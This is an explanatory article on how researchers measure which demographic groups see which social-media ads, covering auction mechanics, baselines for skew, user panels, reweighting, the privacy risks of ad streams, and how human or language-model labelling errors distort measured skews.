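# Measuring which demographic groups see which ads on social platforms: user panels, exposure metrics and what they can prove

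## How an ad reaches a person, and what a skew is

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok sell advertising. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, put the advertising revenue of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, at $35.6 billion for the first three months of 2024. The platforms' software picks the ads for each user separately. Unlike readers of a newspaper, who all get the same ads, two neighbours can use the same app at the same hour and see quite different ones, and neither knows what the other saw.

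Researchers, journalists and regulators want to know whether these differences follow demographic lines. They ask, for example, whether young men see more gambling ads than older women, whether job ads reach men and women equally, and which voters see a party's ads. The early concern was about advertisers. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, were able to place housing ads on Facebook that explicitly excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) recounts the episode. Attention has since widened to include the platforms' software, which determines who sees an ad once the advertiser has paid for it.

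### From purchase to screen

Suppose a fishing tackle shop in a rural county wants to advertise on Facebook. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the steps. The owner first chooses a business objective (here, visits to the shop's website), an audience, and the ad's content (picture, headline and text).

*Targeting* is the advertiser's choice of who may see the ad. Advertisers can select people by characteristics such as age, gender, location, language, interests and past behaviour. They can also upload a list of people they already know, such as customers' phone numbers, which Meta calls a custom audience, or ask the platform to find users who resemble the people on such a list. In the United States, Meta does not let anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit target by age or gender, and a location target for those ads must cover a radius of at least 15 miles. These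 limits don't apply to the tackle shop, whose owner picks adults in the county with an interest in outdoor sports.

The advertiser also sets a budget, but usually does not bid on individual people. Meta's developer page *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads* describes an arrangement in which the advertiser sets a goal and a budget, and the system bids on each *impression*, which is one showing of one ad to one person. The system bids high when a result looks likely and low when it does not.

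When a user scrolls near an ad slot, the system gathers the ads whose targeting includes that user. There are too many to compare closely. Meta (2024) describes a first stage that cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, and larger models then choose among those. The first stage already depends on the user, so it can remove the tackle ad for one user and keep it for another before any close comparison.

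The surviving ads meet in an auction, and the highest bid does not necessarily win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta's models estimate it from behaviour such as earlier clicks, engagement with pages and app installations. The quality score reflects, among other things, how often people hide the ad and whether its language seems sensational. Meta shows the user the ad with the highest total value.

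These figures are made up, because advertisers do not see the real ones. Suppose the system bids $2 per click for the shop and estimates a 2 per cent chance that a user named Ben will click. Multiplying the two gives 4 cents, and the quality score adds 1 cent, for a total of 5. For Ana it estimates a 1 per cent chance, so with the same quality score the total is 3 cents. If the best rival ad totals 4 cents for each of them, Ben sees the fishing tackle ad and Ana sees the rival ad, although the shop's owner did not ask for this difference.

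Ana can also miss the ad for a reason unrelated to her interest in fishing. Suppose the system estimates a 2 per cent chance for both users, so the shop's ad is worth 5 cents in either auction. If a cosmetics company that particularly wants to reach women enters Ana's auction with an ad worth 6 cents, she sees that ad instead. This kind of competition most affects advertisers with small budgets, who are the most likely to lose auctions for users that many others want to reach.

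Real auctions are more complicated than this. According to the 2019 paper by Ali and colleagues, platforms also avoid showing a user the same advertiser's ads in quick succession and may spread a budget over the life of a campaign, but they document little about how they do either.

### Who may see the ad, and who does

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, use two terms to separate the advertiser's part from the platform's. The *eligible audience* is everyone who meets the advertiser's targeting criteria, and the *actual audience* is the people who saw the ad. *Delivery* is the platform's automated choice of who in the eligible audience sees the ad.

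Suppose 10,000 users in the county, 4,500 women and 5,500 men, meet the shop's criteria. They are the eligible audience. The ad reaches 1,000 of them, 400 women and 600 men, before the budget runs out. These 1,000 are the actual audience. Each sees the ad twice, which makes 2,000 impressions.

A group's share of an ad's audience can depend on whether we count people or impressions. In this example, women make up 40 per cent by either measure. But if each of the 400 women had seen the ad three times and each of the 600 men twice, both groups would have received 1,200 impressions. Women would then account for half the impressions but still only 40 per cent of the people reached.

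The limits of the eligible audience are less strict than they used to be. According to Meta's documentation page *Advantage+ audience*, the setting of that name lets the delivery system search beyond the audience the advertiser described. Only some limits stay fixed, including location, minimum age, language and the exclusion of custom audiences. Jon Loomer's *2. Age and Gender*, a guide for people who buy ads on Meta, adds that the setting is on by default and that the system can ignore a preferred age range or gender if doing so brings more results. An advertiser who wants a strict limit has to change the setting, as the tackle shop's owner has done to keep the numbers clean.

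Advertisers can also steer an ad towards a group without excluding anybody. Meta's *Value Rules* let an advertiser raise its bid by up to 1,000 per cent, or lower it by up to 90 per cent, for users of a given age, gender or location. In Meta's example, a business bids 60 per cent more for men aged 25 to 44 and 20 per cent less for women of the same age. The women all stay in the eligible audience, but the advertiser wins fewer of the auctions to reach them. Such a rule takes effect during delivery, but the advertiser chooses it, so it makes sense to class it with targeting when asking who caused a difference. An outsider who sees only the targeting criteria would wrongly attribute the difference to the platform.

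### Skew and its baselines

A *skew* is a difference between groups in their exposure to an ad, or to a category of ads, measured against a stated baseline. Women make up 40 per cent of the people who saw the tackle ad. Whether that is too few, too many or about right depends on the baseline, and several baselines are defensible.

Suppose the county has 100,000 adults, half of them women. Of the 100,000 adults, 60,000 use the platform (36,000 women and 24,000 men). Suppose also that a survey finds that women make up 30 per cent of the platform's local users who are interested in fishing.

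| Baseline | Women's share of the baseline | Women's share of the ad's exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the county | 50% | 40% | 10 points too few |
| Platform users in the county | 60% | 40% | 20 points too few |
| Eligible audience, counted by person | 45% | 40% | 5 points too few |
| Eligible audience, counted by ads seen | 40% | 40% | no skew |
| Users interested in fishing | 30% | 40% | 10 points too many |

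Nothing about the ad or its audience changes from row to row.

The population is the natural baseline when the concern is who receives a piece of information. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that was advertising a website for small-business owners and wanted its ads to reach men and women in proportion to their numbers in the state. For that purpose, a shortfall in one group matters even if that group uses the platform less, because people who never see the ad still miss the information.

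Comparing the ad's audience with the platform's users excludes people whom no ad on the platform could have reached. Studies that compare exposure per user use this baseline, sometimes implicitly. In the example, the ad reached 1.1 per cent of the women on the platform (400 of 36,000) and 2.5 per cent of the men (600 of 24,000). Calling that gap a skew assumes that the two rates should be equal.

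Using the eligible audience as the baseline removes the effect of the advertiser's choice of criteria and leaves only what happened afterwards. That audience can be counted by people or by the ads they saw. Say the eligible women saw an average of 440 ads of all kinds in the past month and the eligible men 540, because the men spent more time on the platform. The women are 45 per cent of the eligible people but account for 40 per cent of all the ads those people saw. They had fewer slots in which a tackle ad could appear, and the five-point gap disappears once the count allows for this.

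The US Department of Justice and Meta chose the count by ads seen when they settled a housing discrimination case in 2022. As Imana and colleagues set out, the *eligible ratio* for a group is its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the ad's eligible audience received over the previous 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the impressions of the ad itself. The settlement then defines a quantity called variance (no relation to the statistical term):

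variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The variance is roughly the smallest fraction of the ad's impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two ratios to match. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and men receive 0.4 of the impressions and women 0.6, the variance is 0.1. For the tackle ad it is zero. This baseline gives more weight to heavy users than to light users, so a group that spends little time on the platform can see little of an ad without being counted as under-served.

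Interest in the product is the baseline most favourable to the platform and the hardest to measure. If few women fish, an advertiser can reasonably say that showing them ads for tackle wastes money. But a platform infers interest largely from past behaviour, and someone who has rarely seen a fishing ad has had few chances to click on one. Interest can also result from earlier inequality. Meta itself gives the example of women who have fewer role models in physics and so express less interest in physics careers. This hardly matters for fishing tackle, but it may be the whole dispute over a job ad, because using existing interest as the baseline would treat the effect of past exclusion as a reason to continue it.

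The right baseline depends on whether the question is about access to information, the advertiser's conduct or the platform's conduct. A skew figure is nearly meaningless without its baseline.

### Three families of cause

A skew can come from *advertiser targeting*. In this example, women are 60 per cent of the platform's users in the county but 45 per cent of the eligible audience. The share fell by 15 points because the owner asked for people interested in outdoor sports, and a larger share of the men than of the women met that description. The owner never mentioned gender and may not have thought about it.

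Women's share falls another five points between the eligible audience and the actual one. The cause in this example is *audience composition*, which means a group's mix of other traits, interests, time spent on the platform and past behaviour. The eligible women spent less time on the platform and saw fewer ads of every sort, and the auction gave men no net preference. Composition can produce a skew like this without anyone having chosen the group. A researcher who knew only the head counts would probably misattribute the drop to *platform delivery*, the predictions and auction through which the platform picks recipients.

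The causes are harder to separate in real cases because they interact. Corpus and Koenecke name predicted relevance, competition and baseline engagement as core drivers of skewed delivery. Predicted relevance and competition act inside the auction, while baseline engagement, the rate at which members of a group click on ads of a given kind, is a property of the group. But the platform's models are trained on those clicks. If women click on tackle ads half as often as men, an accurate model will give them a lower estimated action rate and the auction will show them fewer tackle ads. The skew then starts with a difference in composition, which delivery turns into a difference in exposure. If the model exaggerates the difference in click rates, delivery alone causes the additional skew.

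One can argue that the platform is responsible for a skew even when its click predictions are accurate, because it chose to reward expected clicks. But assigning responsibility requires first knowing what caused the skew. Separating the three causes takes evidence about targeting and about the groups, in addition to a count of who saw the ad.

Even counting who saw an ad is hard, because each person's feed is private. Facebook attaches a "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanation to its ads. According to Castleman and Korolova, it lists the advertiser's choices and, since 2023, some of the user's own activity, but not other advertisers' bids. Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024) add in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* that the explanations do not always match how the system works.

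Outsiders therefore keep their own records or use other methods to learn who sees which ads. In a *user panel*, researchers recruit people, record the ads they see and link those ads to their self-reported demographics. In a *paired-ad experiment*, researchers buy ads that differ in one feature, aim them at the same audience and compare who receives them. Platforms also publish some delivery figures. For the election ads studied in *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025), Meta's public Ad Library gave each ad's reach by age, gender and region, but gave impressions and spending only as ranges.

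## User panels: how exposure is recorded and who is in the sample

Most user panels so far have recorded ads with a browser extension (or plugin), a small program that volunteers add to Chrome or Firefox and that can read the pages they open.

### How an extension captures an ad

Facebook labels its ads "Sponsored", and browser extensions use that label to find them. *Measuring the Facebook Advertising Ecosystem* (Andreou, Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension called AdAnalyst. While the user scrolls, it searches the page's code for the "Sponsored" tag. When it finds one, it copies the ad's picture and text, the advertiser's name and Facebook's ID number for the ad. The number lets researchers distinguish one ad shown twice from two similar ads. AdAnalyst then imitates a click on "Why am I seeing this?" and saves the explanation. Facebook limits how often anyone can request these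 explanations, so AdAnalyst requested only ten an hour and missed some.

The AdAnalyst team worked out its users' ages and genders from those explanations and from Facebook's settings pages, but could not establish an age for about a sixth of them. Later panels ask participants directly. The sign-up form of the Australian Ad Observatory, a volunteer project launched in October 2021, covers gender, age range, postcode, education, income, and whether the person is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The plugin then saves each sponsored post with a link to the participant's de-identified profile (Chen, Tag and colleagues, *When Ads Become Profiles*, 2025). One row of the data might record that participant 417, a woman aged 35 to 44 with a degree, had a betting company's ad in her feed at 8.14 pm on 3 May 2022. The row shows that the ad was on her page, but not whether she looked at it.

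The data a plugin saves limit what researchers can find out later. *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (Arrate, González Cabañas and colleagues, 2018) used a plugin that recorded each ad's time, position and web link. The researchers followed the links only after data collection had ended, when some no longer worked, and identified the advertiser for about three quarters of the ads. The Australian plugin also saves each ad's picture and text, so researchers can still classify an ad if its link stops working.

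Facebook disguises its ad labels to evade ad blockers, which also hides the ads from research plugins. *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) describes a sharp fall in recorded ads around July 2022, and gaps in September and October, when the project's plugin had not kept up with Facebook's changes. A blank week in the data can therefore mean that the person stayed off Facebook or that the plugin had stopped working. A third of the people who signed up never contributed an ad. They seem to have had a different version of Facebook's page, on which the plugin could not detect any advertising, and the team does not know why. Losing these people made the panel smaller, and would also have skewed it if Facebook gave that version to a particular group, such as people with older browsers, rather than assigning it at random.

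### Recording ads on phones

A browser extension cannot read the Facebook app on a phone. Researchers can instead ask users to download their own data from Facebook and share the file, a practice known as data donation (the term also covers plugin panels). This works on any phone and covers past activity, but the file contains only the data that Facebook includes. For example, it can list a betting company among the advertisers that targeted someone without showing how many of the company's ads that person saw.

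ADM+S, the Australian research centre behind the Ad Observatory, has built an Android app that captures the ads themselves. The centre's privacy policy for participants, *The Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit*, explains how it works. The app checks which other app is open. If it is Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, the toolkit records the screen, uses image analysis to pick out the ads and saves screenshots of them in an album. Participants delete any screenshots they do not want to share and send the rest. They do this for two weeks, give an interview and receive $100.

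The ADM+S Centre piloted the method with people who had experienced, or were at risk of, harm from alcohol or gambling. Its *Research reveals Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians* (2024) invites people to join a second phase, especially voters in marginal electorates, older people who may be targets of scam ads, and young people who had received alcohol and gambling ads. Recruiting this way gives a detailed picture of the chosen groups but cannot give a rate for the population. For example, a sample of young people picked because they had received alcohol ads cannot show how many young people receive them.

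Passive tracking takes less effort from participants. *Crepe* (2024) collected Instagram story ads over 24 to 72 hours while people used their phones as usual. For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an Android app took a screenshot every five seconds during selected sessions. That interval suits a study of how people spend their time, but it would be unreliable for counting ad impressions, because someone can scroll past an ad between two screenshots, and an ad that stays on screen for 15 seconds will appear in about three.

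The toolkit's review step protects participants, but it can lead to undercounting because a person embarrassed by gambling ads can delete them. Continuous screen capture avoids this, but it can also record private messages and photographs, which will put some people off joining.

### The Australian and US panels

The early panels recruited whoever their makers could reach. Andreou and colleagues found AdAnalyst users among friends, family and conference audiences, and through a project on Brazil's 2018 election. Of their 622 users, 508 came from the Brazilian project, and 74 per cent of those 508 were men, compared with 57 per cent of Facebook users worldwide. The Madrid panel was larger, with 5,468 users and more than 7 million ads between October 2016 and May 2018. Its members had installed a plugin that estimated how much money Facebook made from them. More recent panels include Citizen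 Browser, run by the news organisation The Markup, and a Colorado panel of 419 users.

Much of the evidence on demographic differences comes from two panels. The Australian one grew slowly until April and May 2022, when the ABC, the national broadcaster, linked to the plugin in its election coverage. Angus and colleagues think many participants came from the ABC's online news audience, which tends to be middle-aged or older, left-leaning and university-educated.

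Chen and colleagues started with over 700,000 ad observations from more than 2,000 of these volunteers, collected between 2021 and 2023. They dropped video-only ads and divided each person's record into sessions. To decide where one session ended and the next began, they looked at the time between consecutive ads. Short gaps are common within a visit to Facebook and long ones separate visits, so a plot of the logarithm of the gaps has a peak for the short ones and then a trough. They put the cut-off halfway between the two:

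cut-off = exp((log of the gap at the peak + log of the gap at the trough) ÷ 2)

A hypothetical user with a peak at 30 seconds and a trough at 84 minutes would have a cut-off of 389 seconds, or about six and a half minutes, which was also the actual average across users. The team then discarded sessions with fewer than 3 or more than 50 ads, and people with fewer than three sessions. This left 891 people and 435,314 impressions, an average of 489 each.

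Of the 891 people, 62 per cent are men and about 76 per cent hold a degree. Most (72.5 per cent) favour Labor or the Greens, the main parties of the left. Only 28 people, or 3 per cent, favour the conservative Coalition, which won over a third of first-preference votes at the 2022 election.

Ali and colleagues recruited the US panel through Facebook ads and Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022 and could earn up to $60. The team enrolled 184 people and counted the 132 who contributed at least 30 ads as active.

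| Group | Recruited | Active | Share of active members | US census share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 96 | 71 | 54% | 51% |
| Born before 1980 | 50 | 44 | 33% | 48% |
| White | 105 | 82 | 62% | 76% |
| Black | 53 | 32 | 24% | 14% |
| Hispanic | 21 | 16 | 12% | 19% |
| Asian | 21 | 16 | 12% | 6% |
| Bachelor's degree or above | 112 | 81 | 61% | 33% |

Some of these departures from the census are deliberate. To have enough people in each group for comparison, the team stopped admitting people from groups that were already full. A panel of 132 that mirrored the country would have had about 18 Black members instead of 32. The shortage of older people was unplanned, and it is worse than the table suggests. The census shares for the younger and older groups add up to only 81 per cent, presumably because they leave out children. Of the people they do count, about 59 per cent belong to the older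 group.

### Who stays out, and who drops out

Everyone in these panels volunteered, and not everyone who agrees to donate data manages to do it. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked over 900 German Facebook users to donate two files of their data. About 80 per cent were willing, but only around a third of them succeeded. People who trusted researchers more were more likely to be willing.

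*Opting in but not Donating?* examined who agreed to donate their Google search histories, and who went on to do so, during Germany's 2025 election. Younger people were more likely to agree and to finish, Green voters were more willing, and education made no systematic difference. The Australian panel also has too many Green voters, but it has too many graduates as well, probably more because of the ABC's audience than because of data donation itself. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) notes that donation rates, and the traits that predict them, can vary by platform. A correction developed for one panel may therefore be wrong for another.

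Tailored messages do little to persuade people who refuse to donate their data. In *Can tailored recruitment messaging increase digital trace data donation compliance?*, de León, Votta and colleagues (2026) responded to refusals with messages that addressed people's stated reasons. Five per cent of the refusers changed their minds, and another 28 per cent agreed only to let the researchers contact them again.

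*How Representative Are Data Donations?*, a conference report by Snurb (2026), lists the lack of data on people who refuse to take part among the main criticisms of the field. Recruiting from a professional survey panel partly solves this, because earlier surveys already describe everyone invited. But *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025), which discusses such a design, warns that the sample may still be biased if privacy-sensitive people decline the plugin. This matters particularly for studies of ads, because someone who refuses a research plugin may also have restricted the data that Facebook uses to choose ads, and so may see a different mix.

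Both main panels recorded Facebook only on desktop and laptop computers. Young people are more likely to use a phone, so a 20-year-old who reads Facebook on a laptop is probably not typical of users that age, though a 70-year-old who does so may be fairly typical. A gap between age groups in the panel could therefore come partly from comparing typical older users with unusual younger ones.

The plugins also miss some ads shown on computers. Both saved ads from the news feed, but Facebook's desktop site has also shown ads in a right-hand column. In the Madrid data, the median user received 39 ads a week in that column and 31 in the feed.

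Dropout and activity thresholds also remove people unevenly. In the US panel, 40 per cent of the Black recruits fell short of the 30-ad threshold, compared with 22 per cent of the white recruits. About a third of the younger group fell short, compared with an eighth of the older group. The threshold removed 52 people, more than a quarter of the participants, but they had contributed under 6 per cent of the impressions. The Australian filters have a similar effect, because someone who opens Facebook for a minute several times a day and sees one or two ads each time has no valid sessions and is dropped from the data. At the other extreme, one participant donated 25,788 ads in 2022, about 3.5 per cent of that year's total, and could make a whole demographic group look heavily exposed in a raw count.

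Ali and colleagues also excluded people who used ad blockers. They had little choice, since a blocker can remove an ad before the extension saves it. But a browser blocker does not affect the phone app, so these people may still see many ads there.

Taking part in a panel may change which ads people see. The Australian plugin gives participants a dashboard of the ads they have been shown, and the US panel's monthly surveys asked people what they liked and disliked about up to 35 of their ads. Either could prompt someone to hide an advertiser or change their ad settings, and so alter the ads they see later. The Madrid plugin's estimate of a user's value to Facebook rose whenever the user clicked on an ad, so curious users had a reason to click. Comparing people's early weeks in a panel with their later ones would reveal such reactions only if they faded over time.

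### What reweighting repairs

Researchers can correct part of the imbalance by weighting. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel, so members of a group that is half as common in the panel as in the population count double.

Suppose 80 per cent of a panel's members hold degrees, among men and women alike, but only 40 per cent of the population does. Graduates get a weight of 0.5 (40 ÷ 80) and non-graduates a weight of 3 (60 ÷ 20). The panel records these numbers of gambling ads per person per month:

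| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 5 | 2 |
| Non-graduates | 10 | 7 |
| Panel average, unweighted | 6 | 3 |
| Panel average, weighted | 8 | 5 |

Men see twice as many gambling ads as women before weighting and 1.6 times as many after. The correction works if graduates in the panel see the same ads as graduates outside it, and likewise for non-graduates. Weighting by gender alone would not have changed this comparison, because it would have changed the average for the whole panel but left the men's and women's averages at 6 and 3.

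Suppose that half of all non-graduate men bet on sport. Those who bet see 18 gambling ads a month and the others see 6, so the true average for non-graduate men is 12. The table gives 10 because only a third of the non-graduate men in the panel bet. The weighted figure for all men should be 9.2 instead of 8. Tripling the weight of the non-graduates leaves the share of bettors among them at a third. Census weights cannot correct that share, because the questionnaire did not ask about betting and the census does not count bettors.

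Weighting also makes estimates less precise. A standard approximation for the effective size of a weighted sample is:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For a panel of 100 people with the weights above, this is 100² ÷ 200, or 50, so correcting for education halves the panel's effective sample size.

Imbalances in real panels can be much larger. To match the 2022 vote, each of the Australian panel's 28 Coalition supporters would need a weight of more than 10, and each Greens supporter a weight of about a third. One Coalition supporter with an unusual feed would then count for as much as 30 Greens supporters. Coalition supporters who install a plugin after reading about it on the ABC's website may also differ from other Coalition supporters in ways that nobody measured.

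Weighting does not add people to a panel's small groups. The Australian panel has 34 people who are unemployed and looking for work, 41 who are unemployed and not looking, and 45 who left school before Year 12, the final year. If 10 of the 34 job-seekers saw a gambling ad, the estimate would be 29 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 14 to 45 per cent. Recording the same 34 people for longer would give a better picture of each person but would not enlarge the group. Splitting the group by gender would leave about 12 women, if women are as common in it as in the whole panel. The US panel has the same problem, with 16 Hispanic members.

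### What an ad stream gives away

Small groups are also a privacy problem. Someone who knows a panel member's postcode, age range and politics may need little more information to identify that person in a group of 28. Angus and colleagues warn that details that are anonymous on their own could re-identify a participant when combined, and the policy for the phone toolkit describes its stored data as re-identifiable.

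The ads a person sees can reveal their traits even if their questionnaire answers are deleted. Chen and colleagues measured this in a version of their study for the 2026 Web Conference. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that also accepts images, without training it on the panel. The model first wrote a description of each ad. It then used the descriptions to guess the person's traits for each session and summarise its reasons, and made a final guess from all of that person's summaries. It inferred gender correctly for about 75 per cent of people.

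The paper's baseline for gender, guesses drawn at random from census proportions, was right half the time. Answering "male" for everyone is a tougher baseline, scoring 63.5 per cent on this panel (though it gets every woman wrong). For party preference, the model scored around 40 per cent, a modest improvement on the 37 per cent from always answering "Labor". On income it did worse than always choosing the most common bracket. It did much better on age, choosing the right one of seven brackets for 41 per cent of people and missing by less than one bracket on average.

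These figures probably understate the risk, because stronger models can infer more from the same ads. In a test on 100 single sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified gender correctly in 60 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 76 per cent. Some panel data are also sensitive without any inference. The targeting details that Ali and colleagues saved with their ads included interests such as "Multiple sclerosis awareness" and "LGBT community".

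Panel teams therefore restrict access to their data. Ali and colleagues do not plan to make theirs generally available, and the Australian project opens its research dashboard only to approved team members. This makes it harder for outsiders to check a result or try a different analysis. Releasing the ads with no link to the people who saw them would remove most of the risk, but nobody could use them to compare demographic groups.

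## Sorting ads into categories

A panel's plugin saves an ad's picture, text and advertiser, but not its category. A person or a program has to decide which ads count as gambling ads before anyone can count how many of them men and women saw. An ad showing a bookmaker's odds on a football match is easy to classify. Ads for a slot-machine game with no cash prizes, a charity lottery or a helpline for problem gamblers are harder, and two teams that classify them differently will report different exposure from the same feeds.

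The two main panel studies used different methods to categorize ads. Ali and colleagues had people read a sample of the ads from their US panel, while Chen and colleagues had a language model label every ad from their Australian panel.

### Coding by hand

A codebook is a written list of categories with definitions and examples, so that several people can label ads the same way. Ali and colleagues drafted theirs in mid-2021 from ads shown to seven pilot participants, then revised it using Facebook's rules, government policy and earlier research.

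| Category | Examples | Ads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially prohibited | Tobacco, weapons, multi-level marketing | 253 | 0.8% |
| Deceptive | Likely scams, "guaranteed" monthly income | 542 | 1.8% |
| Clickbait | Celebrity gossip, offers that hide what they are for | 1,182 | 3.9% |
| Sensitive: financial | Credit cards, loans, mortgages | 1,429 | 4.8% |
| Sensitive: other | Weight loss programmes, online slot machines, alcohol | 631 | 2.1% |
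| Opportunity | Jobs, degree programmes, homes | 2,267 | 7.5% |
| Healthcare | Medical devices, gym equipment, health insurance | 3,564 | 11.9% |
| Political | Campaign ads, petitions | 263 | 0.9% |
| Neutral | Everyday products, local events | 20,596 | 68.5% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because an ad could have more than one code. The table leaves out 2,558 ads for research studies, which were unusually common because the team recruited some of its participants through Facebook.

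The participants saw 88,509 different ads, too many to read, so each month the team drew a random sample of up to 200 ads per participant. It labelled 32,587 ads in total, or 37 per cent. Random sampling roughly preserves each person's mix of ads, but leaves few examples of rare categories. Someone whose ads are 1.8 per cent deceptive would have only three or four deceptive ads in a full monthly sample of 200.

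The researchers coded the first two months of ads themselves, then hired two students and trained them using ads already coded. To decide whether an ad was deceptive, a coder visited the advertised website, looked at the advertiser's Facebook page and read reviews of the business. The team avoided machine learning because they thought automated methods could not investigate ads this way. That objection is weaker now that AI agents can browse the web, though an agent's judgments would also need checking.

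Every month both students and the first author coded the same 5 per cent of the ads, and the team measured how well they agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more often than if they had assigned the same codes at random. Since an ad could have several codes, the team measured partial disagreement by dividing the number of codes that only one of two coders had used by the number that at least one had used. If one coder marks an ad as healthcare and clickbait and the other marks it only as clickbait, their disagreement is one half. Whenever alpha fell below 0.70, the coders went over their differences.

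The final alpha was 0.726, which means that the coders disagreed 27.4 per cent as often as they would have by chance. Because so many ads were neutral, two people coding at random in the proportions above would disagree on only about half of all ads, so the coders disagreed on roughly one ad in seven. This is good agreement for a task with so many judgement calls, but a single figure for all the codes can hide poor agreement on the rare ones. A 5 per cent sample of the ads, for example, would contain only about 27 deceptive ones.

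For the statistical analysis, the team gave each ad only one code, keeping whichever came first in this order: potentially prohibited, deceptive, clickbait, sensitive, opportunity, healthcare, neutral. An ad for "5 Steps My Clients Use to Overcome Anxiety" fits both healthcare and clickbait, so it counts as clickbait. The rule affects few ads overall. *All Things Unequal*, by Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, describes an earlier sample of 3,200 ads, of which 134 had more than one code. But the rule can make a difference in style look like a difference in product. If slot-machine ads aimed at older people have vaguer headlines, more of them will count as clickbait instead of sensitive, and older people will seem to see fewer sensitive ads than they do.

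Definitions can also change between studies. In the earlier codebook, the "sensitive" category covered subjects such as gambling, alcohol and body image, and made up 1 per cent of the ads. In the later one, it also covered loans and credit cards, and made up nearly 7 per cent. A reader comparing the two figures could easily mistake the change of definition for a change in what Facebook showed people.

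### Labelling with a language model

Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each ad's picture, title and slogan, and told it to choose one or more of 45 categories from the Ad Product Taxonomy of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body. According to MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab Updates Taxonomy For Mapping Content To Ads*, the taxonomy describes the product in an ad. Companies can use it to block unwanted kinds of ads, and IAB Canada advises its members to add the new categories to their block lists in *IAB Tech Lab Releases Product Taxonomy 2.0*.

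A list of products separates gambling from alcohol, which the American codebook groups together under "sensitive: other". But it is little use for finding scams, because a scam can advertise any product.

Using a model to sort ads is attractive mainly because it is cheap. In the later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that labelling the ads in 100 sessions and guessing the viewers' traits from them cost 18 cents and took 138 seconds on average. At that rate, all 63,864 sessions would cost about $114 and take about a day, so they didn't need to label only a sample.

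Two annotators checked the model's labels against the original ads for a sample of 100, and a third person settled their disagreements. They judged the industry categories accurate for 97 ads. With three errors in 100, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8 per cent. The result is also an average over all categories. If 1 or 2 per cent of ads are for gambling, a sample of 100 will typically include only one or two of them, far too few to show how well the model recognises gambling.

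The annotators checked the model's labels instead of labelling the ads themselves, which probably made them lenient. One ad invited homeowners to try solar energy. The model put it under home and garden services, green products and real estate, and the human verdict was "accurate". A count of real-estate ads based on these labels would include this one.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok that used automated accounts instead of a panel, used a small vision-language model to sort videos by type of ad and by topic. To check the model, the researchers drew up to five videos of every type for each of eight accounts, including videos in which the model had found no ad, so they could catch ads it had missed. Two of the researchers labelled the sample independently. The model's topics matched one person's labels for 94.9 per cent of the ads and the other's for 85.1 per cent. The gap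 arose mainly because the two disagreed over whether fashion ads belonged under beauty, so an accuracy figure depends partly on whose labels are used for comparison. The team dropped politics because the videos included AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistani politics that were hard for both the model and the humans to label.

### How label errors change a skew

Suppose that gambling ads are 1 per cent of the ads group A sees and 2 per cent of those group B sees. A labeller finds 90 per cent of the gambling ads, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of all other ads. For every 10,000 ads that each group sees, the result is:

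| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True gambling ads | 100 | 200 |
| Gambling ads found | 90 | 180 |
| Other ads wrongly flagged | 99 | 98 |
| Total flagged | 189 | 278 |
| Measured share | 1.89% | 2.78% |

Group B really sees twice as many gambling ads, but the measured ratio is only 1.47. Although this labeller is right about almost 99 per cent of all ads, gambling ads are so rare that a small error rate on the other ads produces about as many false positives as there are real gambling ads. These false positives add nearly the same number to each group's count, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The missed ads don't change the ratio here, because without false positives the counts would be 90 and 180, and the ratio would still be 2.

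A larger panel would not help, since it would only make the estimate of 1.47 more precise. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) makes the general point that label errors can bias later analysis even when accuracy is above 90 per cent.

Errors that differ between groups are worse because they can create a skew where none exists. Suppose gambling ads are 1 per cent of the ads seen by both men and women. The labeller again finds 90 per cent of them, but it also mislabels one in ten ads for sport and video games as gambling. Ads for sport and video games make up 15 per cent of the non-gambling ads that men see and 5 per cent of those that women see. The false positive rate is then 1.5 per cent for men and 0.5 per cent for women, and the measured gambling shares are 2.39 and 1.40 per cent. Men appear to see 1.7 times as much gambling advertising as women,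 even though the labeller did not use any information about who saw each ad.

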